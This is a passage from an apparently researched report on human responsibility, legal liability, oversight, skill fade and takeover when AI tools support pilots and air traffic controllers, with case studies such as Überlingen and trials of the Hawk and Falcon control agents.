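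Suppose the crew in the example decides on B and the AI proposes waiting and then flying to C. The crew may have information the AI lacks, such as that a sick passenger needs a hospital near B. The crew should be able to enter that fact, and the AI should then drop its proposal instead of repeating it every two minutes. The disagreement may instead be about priorities, such as whether to save the passengers a long coach journey or keep more fuel in reserve. More data won't settle that, but the display can show the drawbacks of each choice. If the crew and the AI disagree about when the storm will arrive, both should recheck the forecast.

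*Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* describes an assistant that helps pilots reroute around bad weather. The pilot states a goal, such as passenger comfort, the airline's profit or keeping their own mental capacity free, and negotiates a solution with the assistant. Six pilots compared three versions, one offering decision support, one cooperation and one collaboration. Stating a goal first encourages forward reasoning, since the pilot has to decide what matters before seeing an answer.

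Arguing with the AI takes time, however, and a crew that rejects its advice may have to defend that decision later if the flight goes badly. A tired crew therefore has a reason to give in, so designers need to decide in advance when the AI should stop objecting. A crew with 30 minutes of spare fuel can reasonably consider an objection and answer it. Once the aircraft is descending towards B, a second objection is useful only if something has changed, such as a runway closing, and the crew still has enough fuel to go elsewhere.

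## Who is responsible when an AI-supported decision goes wrong

A controller who accepts poor advice from an AI may have to answer for that decision, and so may a crew that overrules its AI assistant. In such cases, the question "Who was responsible?" can have several correct answers because "responsible" has at least four meanings.

### Four meanings of responsibility

Suppose a tool advises a controller to send a flight down 1,000 feet but fails to account for another aircraft at the lower height. The controller accepts the advice and the crew descends. A late manoeuvre prevents a collision but injures several passengers.

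| Meaning | Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Task responsibility | Whose job was it? | The controller's, whose duty is to keep aircraft apart |
| Causal responsibility | Whose contribution shaped the outcome, and by how much? | The tool's advice and the controller's acceptance both did |
| Accountability | Who has to answer for it? | The controller to the employer and the licensing authority, and the employer to the regulator |
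| Liability | Who has to pay or bear a penalty? | The airline at first, then perhaps the controller's employer or the tool's developer |

A tool can perform a task and affect an outcome, but it can't answer to a regulator or pay compensation. EASA writes in its descent example that the AI "takes responsibility" for speed, meaning that the AI performs that task. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) describes responsibility as passing from people to the system as automation increases, until the system has all of it. It also calls for every decision by the system to be traceable to an accountable person or organisation. These two statements are compatible only if "responsibility" in the first means the task.

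Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline on an international flight must compensate an injured passenger for proven losses up to 151,880 special drawing rights (roughly $200,000), even if the airline did nothing wrong. It can avoid liability above that limit by proving that it was not negligent or that a third party alone caused the harm. An airline that pays can try to recover the money from others, such as the air traffic control provider. Passengers can therefore receive compensation long before anyone settles whether the controller should have questioned the AI tool.

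The EU's new product liability directive also affects developers of AI tools. It counts software, including AI, as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective if the injured person shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The opacity of a learned model could therefore count against its developer in a claim for compensation, although that presumption would not settle whether the controller did anything wrong.

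### What the rules require now

International rules of the air make the pilot in command responsible for the operation of the aircraft, whether or not that pilot is handling the controls. US regulations call the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and … the final authority as to" the operation. In an emergency, the pilot may depart from the rules as far as safety requires. The pilot keeps this responsibility and authority when the autopilot is flying or an AI assistant has recommended the route.

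The FAA's handbook for controllers gives first priority to separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts. European rules place the duty on the air traffic control unit, which must work out where aircraft are in relation to one another and issue clearances that prevent collisions. Individual controllers are licensed and must stop work if they doubt they can do it safely.

Employers have duties that their staff can't carry out for them. In the EU, an air traffic control provider must assess the safety of any change to its "functional system", which the regulation, as quoted by EASA, defines as a combination of procedures, human resources and equipment. This is close to the joint system described earlier. A provider that introduces a conflict-detection tool must therefore show that the controllers, their procedures and the tool are acceptably safe together. An airline must make sure its crews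 are trained and know their responsibilities. On US domestic airline flights, the captain and the dispatcher on the ground are jointly responsible for planning the flight, so both could be responsible for a plan based on a poor fuel forecast.

Manufacturers must show that aircraft equipment works as intended without creating an unacceptable hazard, and must report dangerous failures found in service. Regulators approve the equipment, license the people and oversee the organisations. EASA accepts no liability for the accuracy or completeness of its AI guidance, so a developer that follows it cannot count on the agency to pay if the guidance is wrong.

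### The dispute over the user's accountability

At Levels 1 and 2 of EASA's scale, the user can reject the AI's advice or intervene in its actions. EASA's concept paper is guidance, so it cannot change the binding duties of captains and controllers. EASA treats audits and risk management as part of its own work but leaves other questions of accountability to national or European authorities. In practice, the user still has to answer for a decision made with the tool.

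This is sensible, because a user who could blame the tool for every bad outcome would have less reason to check it. But formal accountability may do little by itself, as Mosier and colleagues' experiment with airline pilots suggested. Users also need the means to check the tool.

IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) argues that controllers "cannot reasonably be held fully accountable" for errors caused by opaque or poorly integrated automation, since they cannot influence how such tools are designed and validated, or the limits within which the tools operate. IFATCA wants responsibility divided among designers, manufacturers, regulators, service providers and operators according to what each controls and knows, and wants the law to recognise that people and AI make some decisions jointly. The word "fully" leaves room for controllers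 to answer for how they use a tool.

Lack of influence over the design is a weak excuse by itself. Controllers did not design their radar either, but they have to answer for using it carelessly. EASA would also meet part of the complaint by having developers involve users' representatives from planning through to approval and document how they did so. But this doesn't help a controller who joins three years later and has never heard of the weakness that a colleague pointed out in a design meeting. IFATCA's references to control and knowledge provide a better test, which is what the user knew, could check and could change in the time available.

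The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that when automation takes over work that people used to do, responsibility shifts from the human operator to the system designer. The designer must set out which responsibilities remain with people and which requirements the system has to meet. The roadmap describes the AI itself as "not accountable for anything" and holds its designer and maintainer accountable unless the law places that responsibility elsewhere.

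The FAA also warns against describing AI as a person, because this makes it unclear who is responsible and suggests that the software will fail in the ways a human does. It says an AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a co-pilot, whereas EASA uses a "virtual co-pilot" as an example of Level 2B. The difference could matter in a dispute. A captain may reasonably delegate a task to a qualified colleague, who is then accountable for doing it badly. If the captain delegates the task to software, any accountability for its performance has to fall on a person or an organisation.

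The FAA's position has two limits. It makes an exception for duties that the law assigns elsewhere, which covers many cases in the cockpit because US law still makes the captain directly responsible for the flight. The roadmap is also about aircraft and related systems and excludes AI that makes the use of airspace more efficient, so it does not address who is responsible for a poor forecast by SMART, the FAA's traffic-planning tool.

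The table applies the three-part test to four situations from earlier sections. It assumes that the planning controller's training covered the tool's weakness in storms.

| Situation | What the user knew | What the user could check | What the user could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning controller uses a forecast 20 minutes ahead | That the tool is poor in storms | The weather and a colleague's opinion | The plan for the sector |
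| En-route controller relies on a frozen conflict list | Nothing of the lost data feed | The radar, but with no cue to look | Little, with two minutes left |
| Crew receives a collision-avoidance command | That it must obey | Almost nothing in five seconds | The flight path, as commanded |
| Local manager receives a SMART recommendation | Perhaps not how often the forecasts are wrong | Local staffing and traffic | Whether to adopt the plan |

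In the first situation, holding the planning controller accountable is fair to both sides, because the controller knew about the weakness and had time to allow for it. The controller with the frozen list should answer for how they handled the traffic after discovering the fault. The developer and the provider that accepted the display are mainly responsible for its failure to show that the data were old, as IFATCA and the FAA would both argue. A crew that obeys a collision-avoidance command has done its duty even if the command was wrong. The local manager should answer for adopting the plan, but the FAA should answer for whether the manager had the error rates needed to judge it.

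The test could still be unfair if an employer could satisfy it merely by mentioning a weakness on page 140 of a manual. Investigators should therefore ask whether training and the display made that information usable when the controller had to decide.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how, when nobody asks these questions, the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over how it behaved. She names this after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisations behind it.

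One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew put the aircraft into a stall and never recovered. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they also had to take over suddenly with unreliable information. They had little practice flying by hand at cruising altitude because automation did most of the flying there. An account that begins when the autopilot disconnects will be mostly about the pilots' mistakes and leave out most of these conditions.

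Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone is useful as a warning, but it doesn't show how much blame a particular user deserves. A user may have been both careless and badly equipped, and calling them a crumple zone doesn't separate the two. Elish also chose cases that illustrate the pattern, so they can't show how common it is.

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, a system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. "The pilot remains the decision-maker", the company says, and it intends the software's reasoning to be traceable. The statement describes a real division of work only if the crew can follow that reasoning in time to use it. Otherwise, the pilot has formal authority over a decision that the software has largely made, and investigators will question the pilot about it first.

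### Measuring the user's causal share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer (2020) proposed a way to put a number on causal responsibility in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction With Automation*. They define the human share as the proportion of the uncertainty in the outcome that remains once everything the automation contributed is known:

human share = H(outcome given the automation) / H(outcome)

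H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The share is 0 if the automation's contribution completely determines the outcome, and 1 if knowing that contribution doesn't help predict it.

Suppose a controller resolves each crossing conflict by moving either the northbound or the eastbound flight. A tool recommends each option half the time, and the controller follows the advice 95% of the time, whichever option it is. Both outcomes are then equally common, so H(outcome) is 1 bit. Once the advice is known, the remaining uncertainty is

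−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.286 bits

and the controller's share is about 0.29. It is higher than the 5% of cases in which the controller departs from the advice because nobody who sees only the advice can tell when those departures will come.

| How often the controller follows evenly split advice | Human share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

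The human share also depends on the mix of advice. If the tool recommends moving the northbound flight 90% of the time and the controller still follows 95% of its recommendations of either kind, the share rises to 0.49. The controller behaves the same way, but the outcomes are more predictable, so the cases where the controller rejects the advice account for more of the uncertainty. Two control centres could therefore report different human shares only because their traffic differs.

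Douer and Meyer later tested the model in two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with help from automated systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the responsibility people actually had and with how responsible they felt. The main exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better system. They relied on it less than they should have and so took a larger share of the responsibility than was ideal. Douer and Meyer concluded that giving a person a formal role in a decision does not ensure that they contribute much to it.

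That makes the measure a useful check on claims of human oversight. If a provider says that controllers supervise a tool, but the human share calculated from its logs is 0.01, someone should find out why. The reason can't be inferred from the share alone. A controller's share is zero whether they examine every recommendation and rightly agree each time or accept everything unread. It is also zero if they always do the opposite of what the tool recommends, because the advice still predicts the outcome perfectly. In the main example, the 5% of decisions that depart from the tool's advice could be skilled corrections or accidental slips.

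The measure is also an average over many decisions, while a regulator or court usually has to judge one. A controller with an average share of 0.08 may still have caused an accident alone by overruling good advice. The calculation also counts everything outside the operator's share as "automation", including the choices of the developer who trained the tool and the manager who bought it. And it does not establish how much anyone ought to have contributed. A small human share may be right when the tool issues a collision-avoidance command but alarming when the decision is where to divert.

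### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev 154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board, many of them schoolchildren. Both aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet on crossing routes, under the control of the Swiss provider Skyguide in Zurich. This account comes from the 2004 report of Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU.

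| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Onboard systems warn both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev's system commands a climb and the Boeing's commands a descent |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports by radio that it is descending on its system's command |
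| 8 | The Tupolev's system commands a faster climb |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at just under 35,000 feet |

The onboard system told the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb, which would have moved the aircraft apart if both crews had obeyed. The Boeing's crew obeyed, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended. The controller did not know about the system's commands because the equipment did not send them to the ground, and he missed the Boeing crew's report while dealing with another aircraft.

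The Zurich controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, an arrangement that Skyguide's management had tolerated at night for years. Because of maintenance, the radar software was running in a reduced mode that gave no visual warning of predicted conflicts, and the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres were out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict developing and tried to call Zurich but could not get through.

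The BFU identified two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew continued to descend after receiving a collision-avoidance instruction to climb. The BFU also found systemic causes, including Skyguide's night staffing and the poor integration of collision-avoidance systems into aviation as a whole. The rules and manuals from ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory.

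The controller could have prevented the accident by acting a minute or two earlier, so he bore causal responsibility. But he did not know about the onboard commands and had lost two of the ways he might have learned of the conflict sooner. The Tupolev's crew knew that the two instructions disagreed, but had about half a minute to choose between them and no clear common rule to follow. Managers, regulators and the manufacturer had years to provide that rule and ensure adequate staffing.

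In February 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash killed the controller at his home. The courts later put more of the responsibility on the organisations. In 2006, a German court ruled that Germany was liable to the Tupolev's airline because the country had handed control of its airspace to Skyguide without a valid legal basis. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide and acquitted four other employees. Three of the managers received suspended prison sentences and the fourth was fined. Spanish courts held two companies behind the collision-avoidance equipment liable and awarded compensation to families.

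ICAO clarified its procedures in 2003. A crew that receives a collision-avoidance command must follow it, even if a controller has instructed otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The crew must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the command. Once the pilot reports the command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. While the aircraft is departing from its clearance to follow the command, the controller is not responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre.

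While the rule applies, the controller has neither the authority to direct the aircraft nor the duty to keep it separated from other traffic. The rule still relies on good communication, because a controller who has not heard the crew report its manoeuvre may issue a contrary instruction. The Boeing's crew reported its descent 23 seconds after the command.

A general rule that AI advice takes precedence would be much harder to justify than one for collision-avoidance systems, which do one narrow job and coordinate their commands between aircraft. Two AI tools that recommend routes, one in the control centre and one in the cockpit, might use different data and have no way to coordinate. But machine learning does not in itself rule out precedence. According to the FAA, the latest collision-avoidance standard, ACAS X, uses risk models developed through machine learning. The case for obeying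 it without a check rests on its narrow purpose, extensive testing and coordination between aircraft, and on the lack of time to do anything else.

### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system safely. These requirements largely overlap with the questions of what a user knew, could check and could change. However, Article 14 sets no minimum time for these tasks, so a controller with 20 seconds to veto a clearance could have all of these abilities but no time to use them.

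The Act applies to most of aviation indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law so that the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes rules on AI safety components. These requirements, in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, include human oversight, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy and cybersecurity. Stroeve and colleagues explain that the amendments cover airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft.

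Article 108 does not refer to Section 3 of the Act, which contains the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems. One of those duties is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Aviation already has detailed rules on training and staffing, but somebody has to extend them to AI. Otherwise, a tool could have a well-designed override button that the controller has never practised using.

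EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to Section 2. According to Ryan, EASA published the proposal in November 2025, took comments until March, and had not published its responses as of September 2026. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. EASA lists the regulations on aircrew, controller licensing and air traffic services among those involved. Until these rules are in place, Article 14 shows what the EU wants from human oversight but does not give a controller or captain a detailed standard to point to after an accident.

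EASA's guidance says developers should ensure that a system carries no risk of creating over-reliance, which it distinguishes from ordinary reliance by whether the user can still oversee the system. Taken literally, "no risk" would exclude most useful tools, since experiments have repeatedly found that some users miss problems an aid fails to announce. A workable rule would limit how often users may miss such problems and require the developer to measure how often they do. EASA comes closer to this by asking for tests to confirm that users can oversee the system.

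### Just culture and the record of what happened

Regulators and employers need pilots and controllers to report mistakes and near misses, including those that involve AI. People are less likely to report if they could lose their licence for it. The EU's regulation on occurrence reporting therefore protects what it calls just culture, which means that frontline staff should not be punished for actions or decisions that fit their experience and training. The protection does not cover gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Accident investigations likewise aim to prevent further accidents without assigning blame or liability. Prosecutors and civil courts can still conduct their own cases.

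AI advice makes the boundary harder to draw because investigators can compare it with the user's decision. A controller may seem careless for not questioning bad advice, or arrogant for rejecting good advice. Stroeve and colleagues argue that preserving just culture will take arguments that stand up in court. These would have to protect people who made an honest and reasonable judgement about whether to follow AI advice, or whether to intervene when an AI's action seemed dangerous.

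Hindsight can make a reasonable decision look negligent. Even the ideal user in the earlier alert example occasionally dismissed a true alert. If that led to an accident, the record would show that the tool had given a correct warning and the controller had ignored it. To judge the decision fairly, investigators would need to know how often similar alerts had been false and what the controller could see at the time.

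EASA wants AI systems to record operational data for continuing safety assessment, monitoring by the developer, and the investigation of accidents and incidents. The data should be enough to explain afterwards how the system behaved and interacted with its user. Existing flight recorders store the aircraft's movements and cockpit sounds, but they may not show which options an AI assistant offered on a tablet or how it ranked them.

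In the case of the frozen conflict list, a log of the tool's calculations would contain no alert for the two aircraft, and an investigator could conclude that the tool had wrongly judged them safe. A more complete log would show when the route data stopped arriving, what remained on the controller's screen, whether any warning appeared, and what the controller entered and when. From these records, the investigator would see that the controller had no indication of the fault, and would turn to the display and the people who approved it.

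Investigators would also need to know which version of a learned model was running, because a developer may have retrained it since the incident. They may need the exact input data to rerun that version and check whether it gives the same advice. A log can show that an explanation was on the screen for four seconds but not that the controller read it, so investigators still need interviews. Controllers will speak more openly in them if they trust the people who hold the data.

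If managers used the same records to assess controllers on every recommendation they rejected, controllers would learn that agreeing with the tool was safer for their careers. A high acceptance rate would then be a poor measure of the advice's quality. EASA asks developers to tell users that they are working with an AI and whether it records personal data. Before the tool goes into service, providers and airlines could also agree on a rule with controllers and pilots about who may see records of individual decisions and for what purpose. Safety staff could then use anonymous records to study disagreements with the tool across a control centre, and identify individuals only when investigating a specific incident.

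## The work left to the user: supervision, takeover and skill

Controllers and pilots who are responsible for an AI tool's work need to be able to take over that work themselves. This is hard to do well after weeks of watching the tool succeed, and monitoring the tool is itself a new task.

Suppose an AI agent, a program that chooses and issues clearances itself, takes over solving the crossing conflicts in a sector. The controller no longer solves them, but has to monitor the agent, check any solution that looks odd and set limits, such as telling it to leave alone the flights going around a storm. The controller also has to pass on agreements with neighbouring sectors, recover the traffic if the agent fails, and report its errors so the developer can correct them.

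*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, uses air traffic control as an example. It lists failures such as a tool solving one conflict but creating another, or lacking information the controller has. It also warns that automation can disrupt teamwork if it doesn't account for how people coordinate through shared displays and records. A planning controller may read a colleague's intentions from notes on the flight strips. If an agent takes over the colleague's work and writes no notes, the planning controller has to learn what the agent intends some other way.

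### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why the work that automation leaves to people can be harder than the work it takes over. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some flight-deck examples, but its explanation applies to anyone who must step in when automation fails.

Physical skills fade without use, especially the ability to judge the timing and size of each correction. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Yet users usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

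They also lack an up-to-date picture. People who control a process by hand keep predictions and plans in mind as well as readings, and that picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A controller can take over a sector within minutes, but has a colleague there to give a briefing, and an agent that has just failed may leave the user without one.

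Monitoring doesn't fill these gaps. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events beyond about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making users keep a written log doesn't solve this, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Software may also make decisions faster and from more data than a person could, so the user can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

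A more reliable tool gives its user less practice, and the failures that remain are rarer and stranger. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. The problem can stay hidden for a generation, because the first people to supervise a new system learned to do the job by hand. Today's controllers also learned without AI agents, so trials with them can't show how well someone who had trained with an agent from the first day would cope without it. In its 2024 guidance, IFATCA expects controllers to face pressure to move from controlling to monitoring even if full automation never arrives.

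### Which skills fade

Bainbridge's argument implies that skills will fade, but not which ones or how quickly. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios with varying amounts of automation, while the researchers graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and serious trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

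That last finding suggests that attentive supervision preserves some skill, but it is a correlation among 16 people. Pilots with weaker skills may instead find it harder to stay involved.

A larger study found that hand-flying skill fades too. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported on 126 airline pilots who flew a landing approach by hand, without the usual automated guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots did. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. The two studies' findings may differ because a pilot can still fly acceptably after losing some precision.

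Mohrmann (2026), in *Solving the brittleness problem*, describes a related loss in whole crews. Very reliable aircraft and strict training in procedures produce crews who handle anticipated situations well but struggle to make sense of unfamiliar ones. Mohrmann illustrates this with accidents from the past two decades, which can show that the pattern exists but leave out the crews who improvised successfully.

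There is much less evidence on controllers, partly because they still make their decisions themselves, as Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. Researchers therefore cannot yet test the skills of controllers who have supervised an agent for years. Procter and Rouncefield cite recent warnings that purely supervisory work would erode controllers' skills, but these warnings are not measurements of skill loss. Casner's results suggest testing whether controllers who still give clear instructions by radio have lost the ability to see several minutes ahead which aircraft will need them.

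### Supervising an agent or taking its advice

Procter and Rouncefield describe two ways controllers might work with the agents from Project Bluebird, the UK research programme. The controller could supervise an agent that controls the sector, stepping in when an action looks wrong. Alternatively, the controller could control the sector and accept or reject the agent's recommendations. The table compares the likely demands of each.

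| | Agent controls, controller supervises | Agent recommends, controller controls |
|---|---|---|
| User's tasks | Monitor all clearances, set limits, step in, recover the sector | Plan the traffic, judge each recommendation, issue clearances |
| Information needed | The agent's plans for every aircraft, and a warning when it nears its limits | The reason for this recommendation, the aircraft it takes into account, and the time left to decide |
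| Time to take over | Possibly minutes, because the controller must rebuild the picture | Short, if the controller has kept planning independently |
| Skill at risk | Nearly all of it, from spotting conflicts to timing instructions | Mainly finding solutions |

NATS, the UK provider, is committed to keeping humans in the loop for the foreseeable future, according to Procter's article in Stuff. Either arrangement could meet that commitment, so the commitment doesn't determine how much control work humans will do.

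Taking a tool's advice seems better for skill than supervising it, unless the controller accepts 95% of its recommendations after a glance, which amounts to supervision. A controller who first works out every solution keeps the skill but saves little time. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which a computer's help made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's.

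The choice also depends on how good the agents are. Carvell and colleagues tested two prototype agents, Hawk and Falcon, using exams from the basic course for NATS trainees. Hawk follows rules drawn from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon searches for efficient routes and heights that keep all aircraft apart. Each agent controlled a fictional sector in three half-hour exercises that its developers had not seen. Instructors wrote reports on each run, and a certified assessor gave the final grades.

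| Agent and date of test | Areas graded satisfactory | Areas graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | Safety, controlling, planning and coordination |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Neither agent passed, because a pass requires a satisfactory grade in every area. Hawk improved after its developers made it identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. Falcon may be the agent that Richard Cannon of NATS describes in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*. If so, its difficulties had a different source. Cannon says that the agent struggled with long-term planning after the team had to limit how far ahead it planned so that it could keep up with the exam.

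The assessors reported that both agents kept the aircraft apart, but the safety grades reflect a stricter standard. Trainees must give clearances that will keep aircraft separated even if no further instruction follows. Clearing an aircraft to climb to 1,000 feet below a crossing flight meets this standard, but clearing it to climb through that flight's height, on the expectation that the flight will have passed by then, doesn't. The assessor found six cases in which Hawk failed to ensure separation in this way, as well as one unsafe clearance. This matters a great deal to a supervisor because an agent that depends on its own next instruction leaves a conflict behind if it stops before giving it.

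The exams tested the agents alone and left out radio work and human factors, so the results provide little evidence of how well a controller could supervise an agent. Bluebird also plans trials in which an agent directs digital copies of real flights. Aerospace America reports that researchers will compare the agent's performance with that of the controllers handling the real traffic at Swanwick, the London area control centre.

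*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, November 2026) reports preliminary findings on what a supervisor would need to see. Controllers watched both agents run a simulated sector and commented aloud. The display marked the aircraft that the agent treated as relevant to a selected flight, listed recent clearances and, for Falcon, showed the planned routes.

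The markings helped controllers diagnose mistakes. For example, Hawk had treated a slower aircraft as a hazard even though the one behind was only 12 knots faster and would take 25 minutes to gain five miles on it. But the controllers could not work out why Hawk kept giving headings to another flight that could have gone back to its own navigation. Falcon's plans gave them more information but were harder to take in, and one comment was that they were "a lot to interpret".

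The controllers often thought the agents fell short of good controlling, and they grew more negative as lapses recurred. They had no traffic of their own to manage, so a supervisor in live operations would probably find Falcon's plans even harder to follow. Bainbridge argued that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. On that view, a supervised agent's plan may be better if it uses slightly more fuel but is easier for the supervisor to follow.

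### A takeover against the clock

Suppose an agent stops issuing clearances without warning, and the pairs of aircraft it was about to separate will come too close in six minutes. The supervising controller takes 60 seconds to notice that a flight has missed a turn, and another 30 to understand that the agent has failed. The controller then needs five seconds per aircraft to rebuild a mental picture of the traffic, and 50 seconds to resolve each conflict, including the radio call. These times are invented, as is the assumption that about one pair of aircraft in 30 is in conflict.

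| Aircraft | Pairs | Conflicts | Failure understood | Picture rebuilt | Last conflict resolved | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 1 | 1 min 30 s | 2 min 10 s | 3 min | 3 min |
| 12 | 66 | 2 | 1 min 30 s | 2 min 30 s | 4 min 10 s | 1 min 50 s |
| 16 | 120 | 4 | 1 min 30 s | 2 min 50 s | 6 min 10 s | None (10 s late) |

Doubling the traffic from 8 to 16 aircraft adds only 40 seconds to the scan but produces four times as many conflicts, and the controller can talk to only one crew at a time. A provider that uses an agent to give each controller more aircraft therefore leaves the controller less time to take over if the agent fails.

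Lost skill makes this worse. A controller who is out of practice and needs 70 seconds per conflict would finish the 16-aircraft sector after seven and a half minutes. The agent's technique also matters. If its clearances had ensured separation, leaving only one of the four conflicts urgent, the practised controller would finish in three minutes and 40 seconds.

An alarm that cut the first 90 seconds to ten would save 80 seconds. A controller who had been taking advice and already knew the traffic would save the same time by skipping the scan. Bainbridge warned that automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, and concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

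### One pilot at the controls in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly part of the cruise alone while the other slept, for two to two and a half hours at a time. A takeover could then require waking the sleeping pilot first. The aim is to use fewer pilots on long flights, which often carry a third or fourth so that they can take turns to rest. EU rules currently require at least two pilots on commercial jets.

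EASA commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on two simulator experiments, a large survey and earlier research. The table summarises how the second pilot's work would move to automation, the cabin crew or the ground.

| Second pilot's work | Proposed replacement | Finding |
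|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a colleague is ill or asleep | Sensors, prompts that need a response, visits by cabin crew | No single instrument detects every form of incapacity |
| Checking decisions and settings | Software for predictable tasks, self-checking for the rest | No full substitute |
| Sharing the work after a failure | Autopilot, automatic emergency descent, guided checklists | Workload can become high |
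| Helping with radio calls | Text messages by data link | Fewer misunderstandings likely, but one pilot does all the communicating |
| Helping to plan a diversion | Plans made before departure, advice from the ground | One lone pilot made an error in choosing an airport |

The pilot who made that error corrected it only after the resting colleague had returned and they had worked through the decision together.

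In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice a colleague's subtle incapacity. If one pilot flew alone while the other rested, and cabin crew checked every 15 minutes, the flying pilot could be unconscious for almost that long before anyone knew. People can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, so it could take about 50 minutes before a fully alert pilot was in control. The autopilot would keep flying, but some emergencies need a pilot sooner. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which the resting pilot would have to wake up and put on a mask.

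The proposal has a precedent in European guidance, which already lets one pilot sleep in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover, while the other flies. In the simulator, crews who had just ended a solo period handled an engine fire as well as other crews did. This is only partly reassuring, because few pilots took part and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Also, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

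Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, but they did not show that the idea is unsafe. They couldn't judge how well several supporting systems would work because manufacturers had not given details of them. They also expected no savings from longer duty periods, because they found no sign that regulators would relax the limits on flying time.

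EASA accepted the conclusion and turned its rulemaking towards "smart cockpit" technology for crews of two. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further. According to FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit*, a decision on the rules is unlikely before the end of the decade. Dubois writes in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly may stay at the research stage for some years.

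The pilots' federation IFALPA has told ICAO that automation cannot compensate for having only one pilot without compromising safety. EASA leaves the question open, and its plan could provide evidence. If a sensor fails to detect that a pilot is drowsy while a second pilot is present, the second pilot can step in, and the sensor's failure is recorded.

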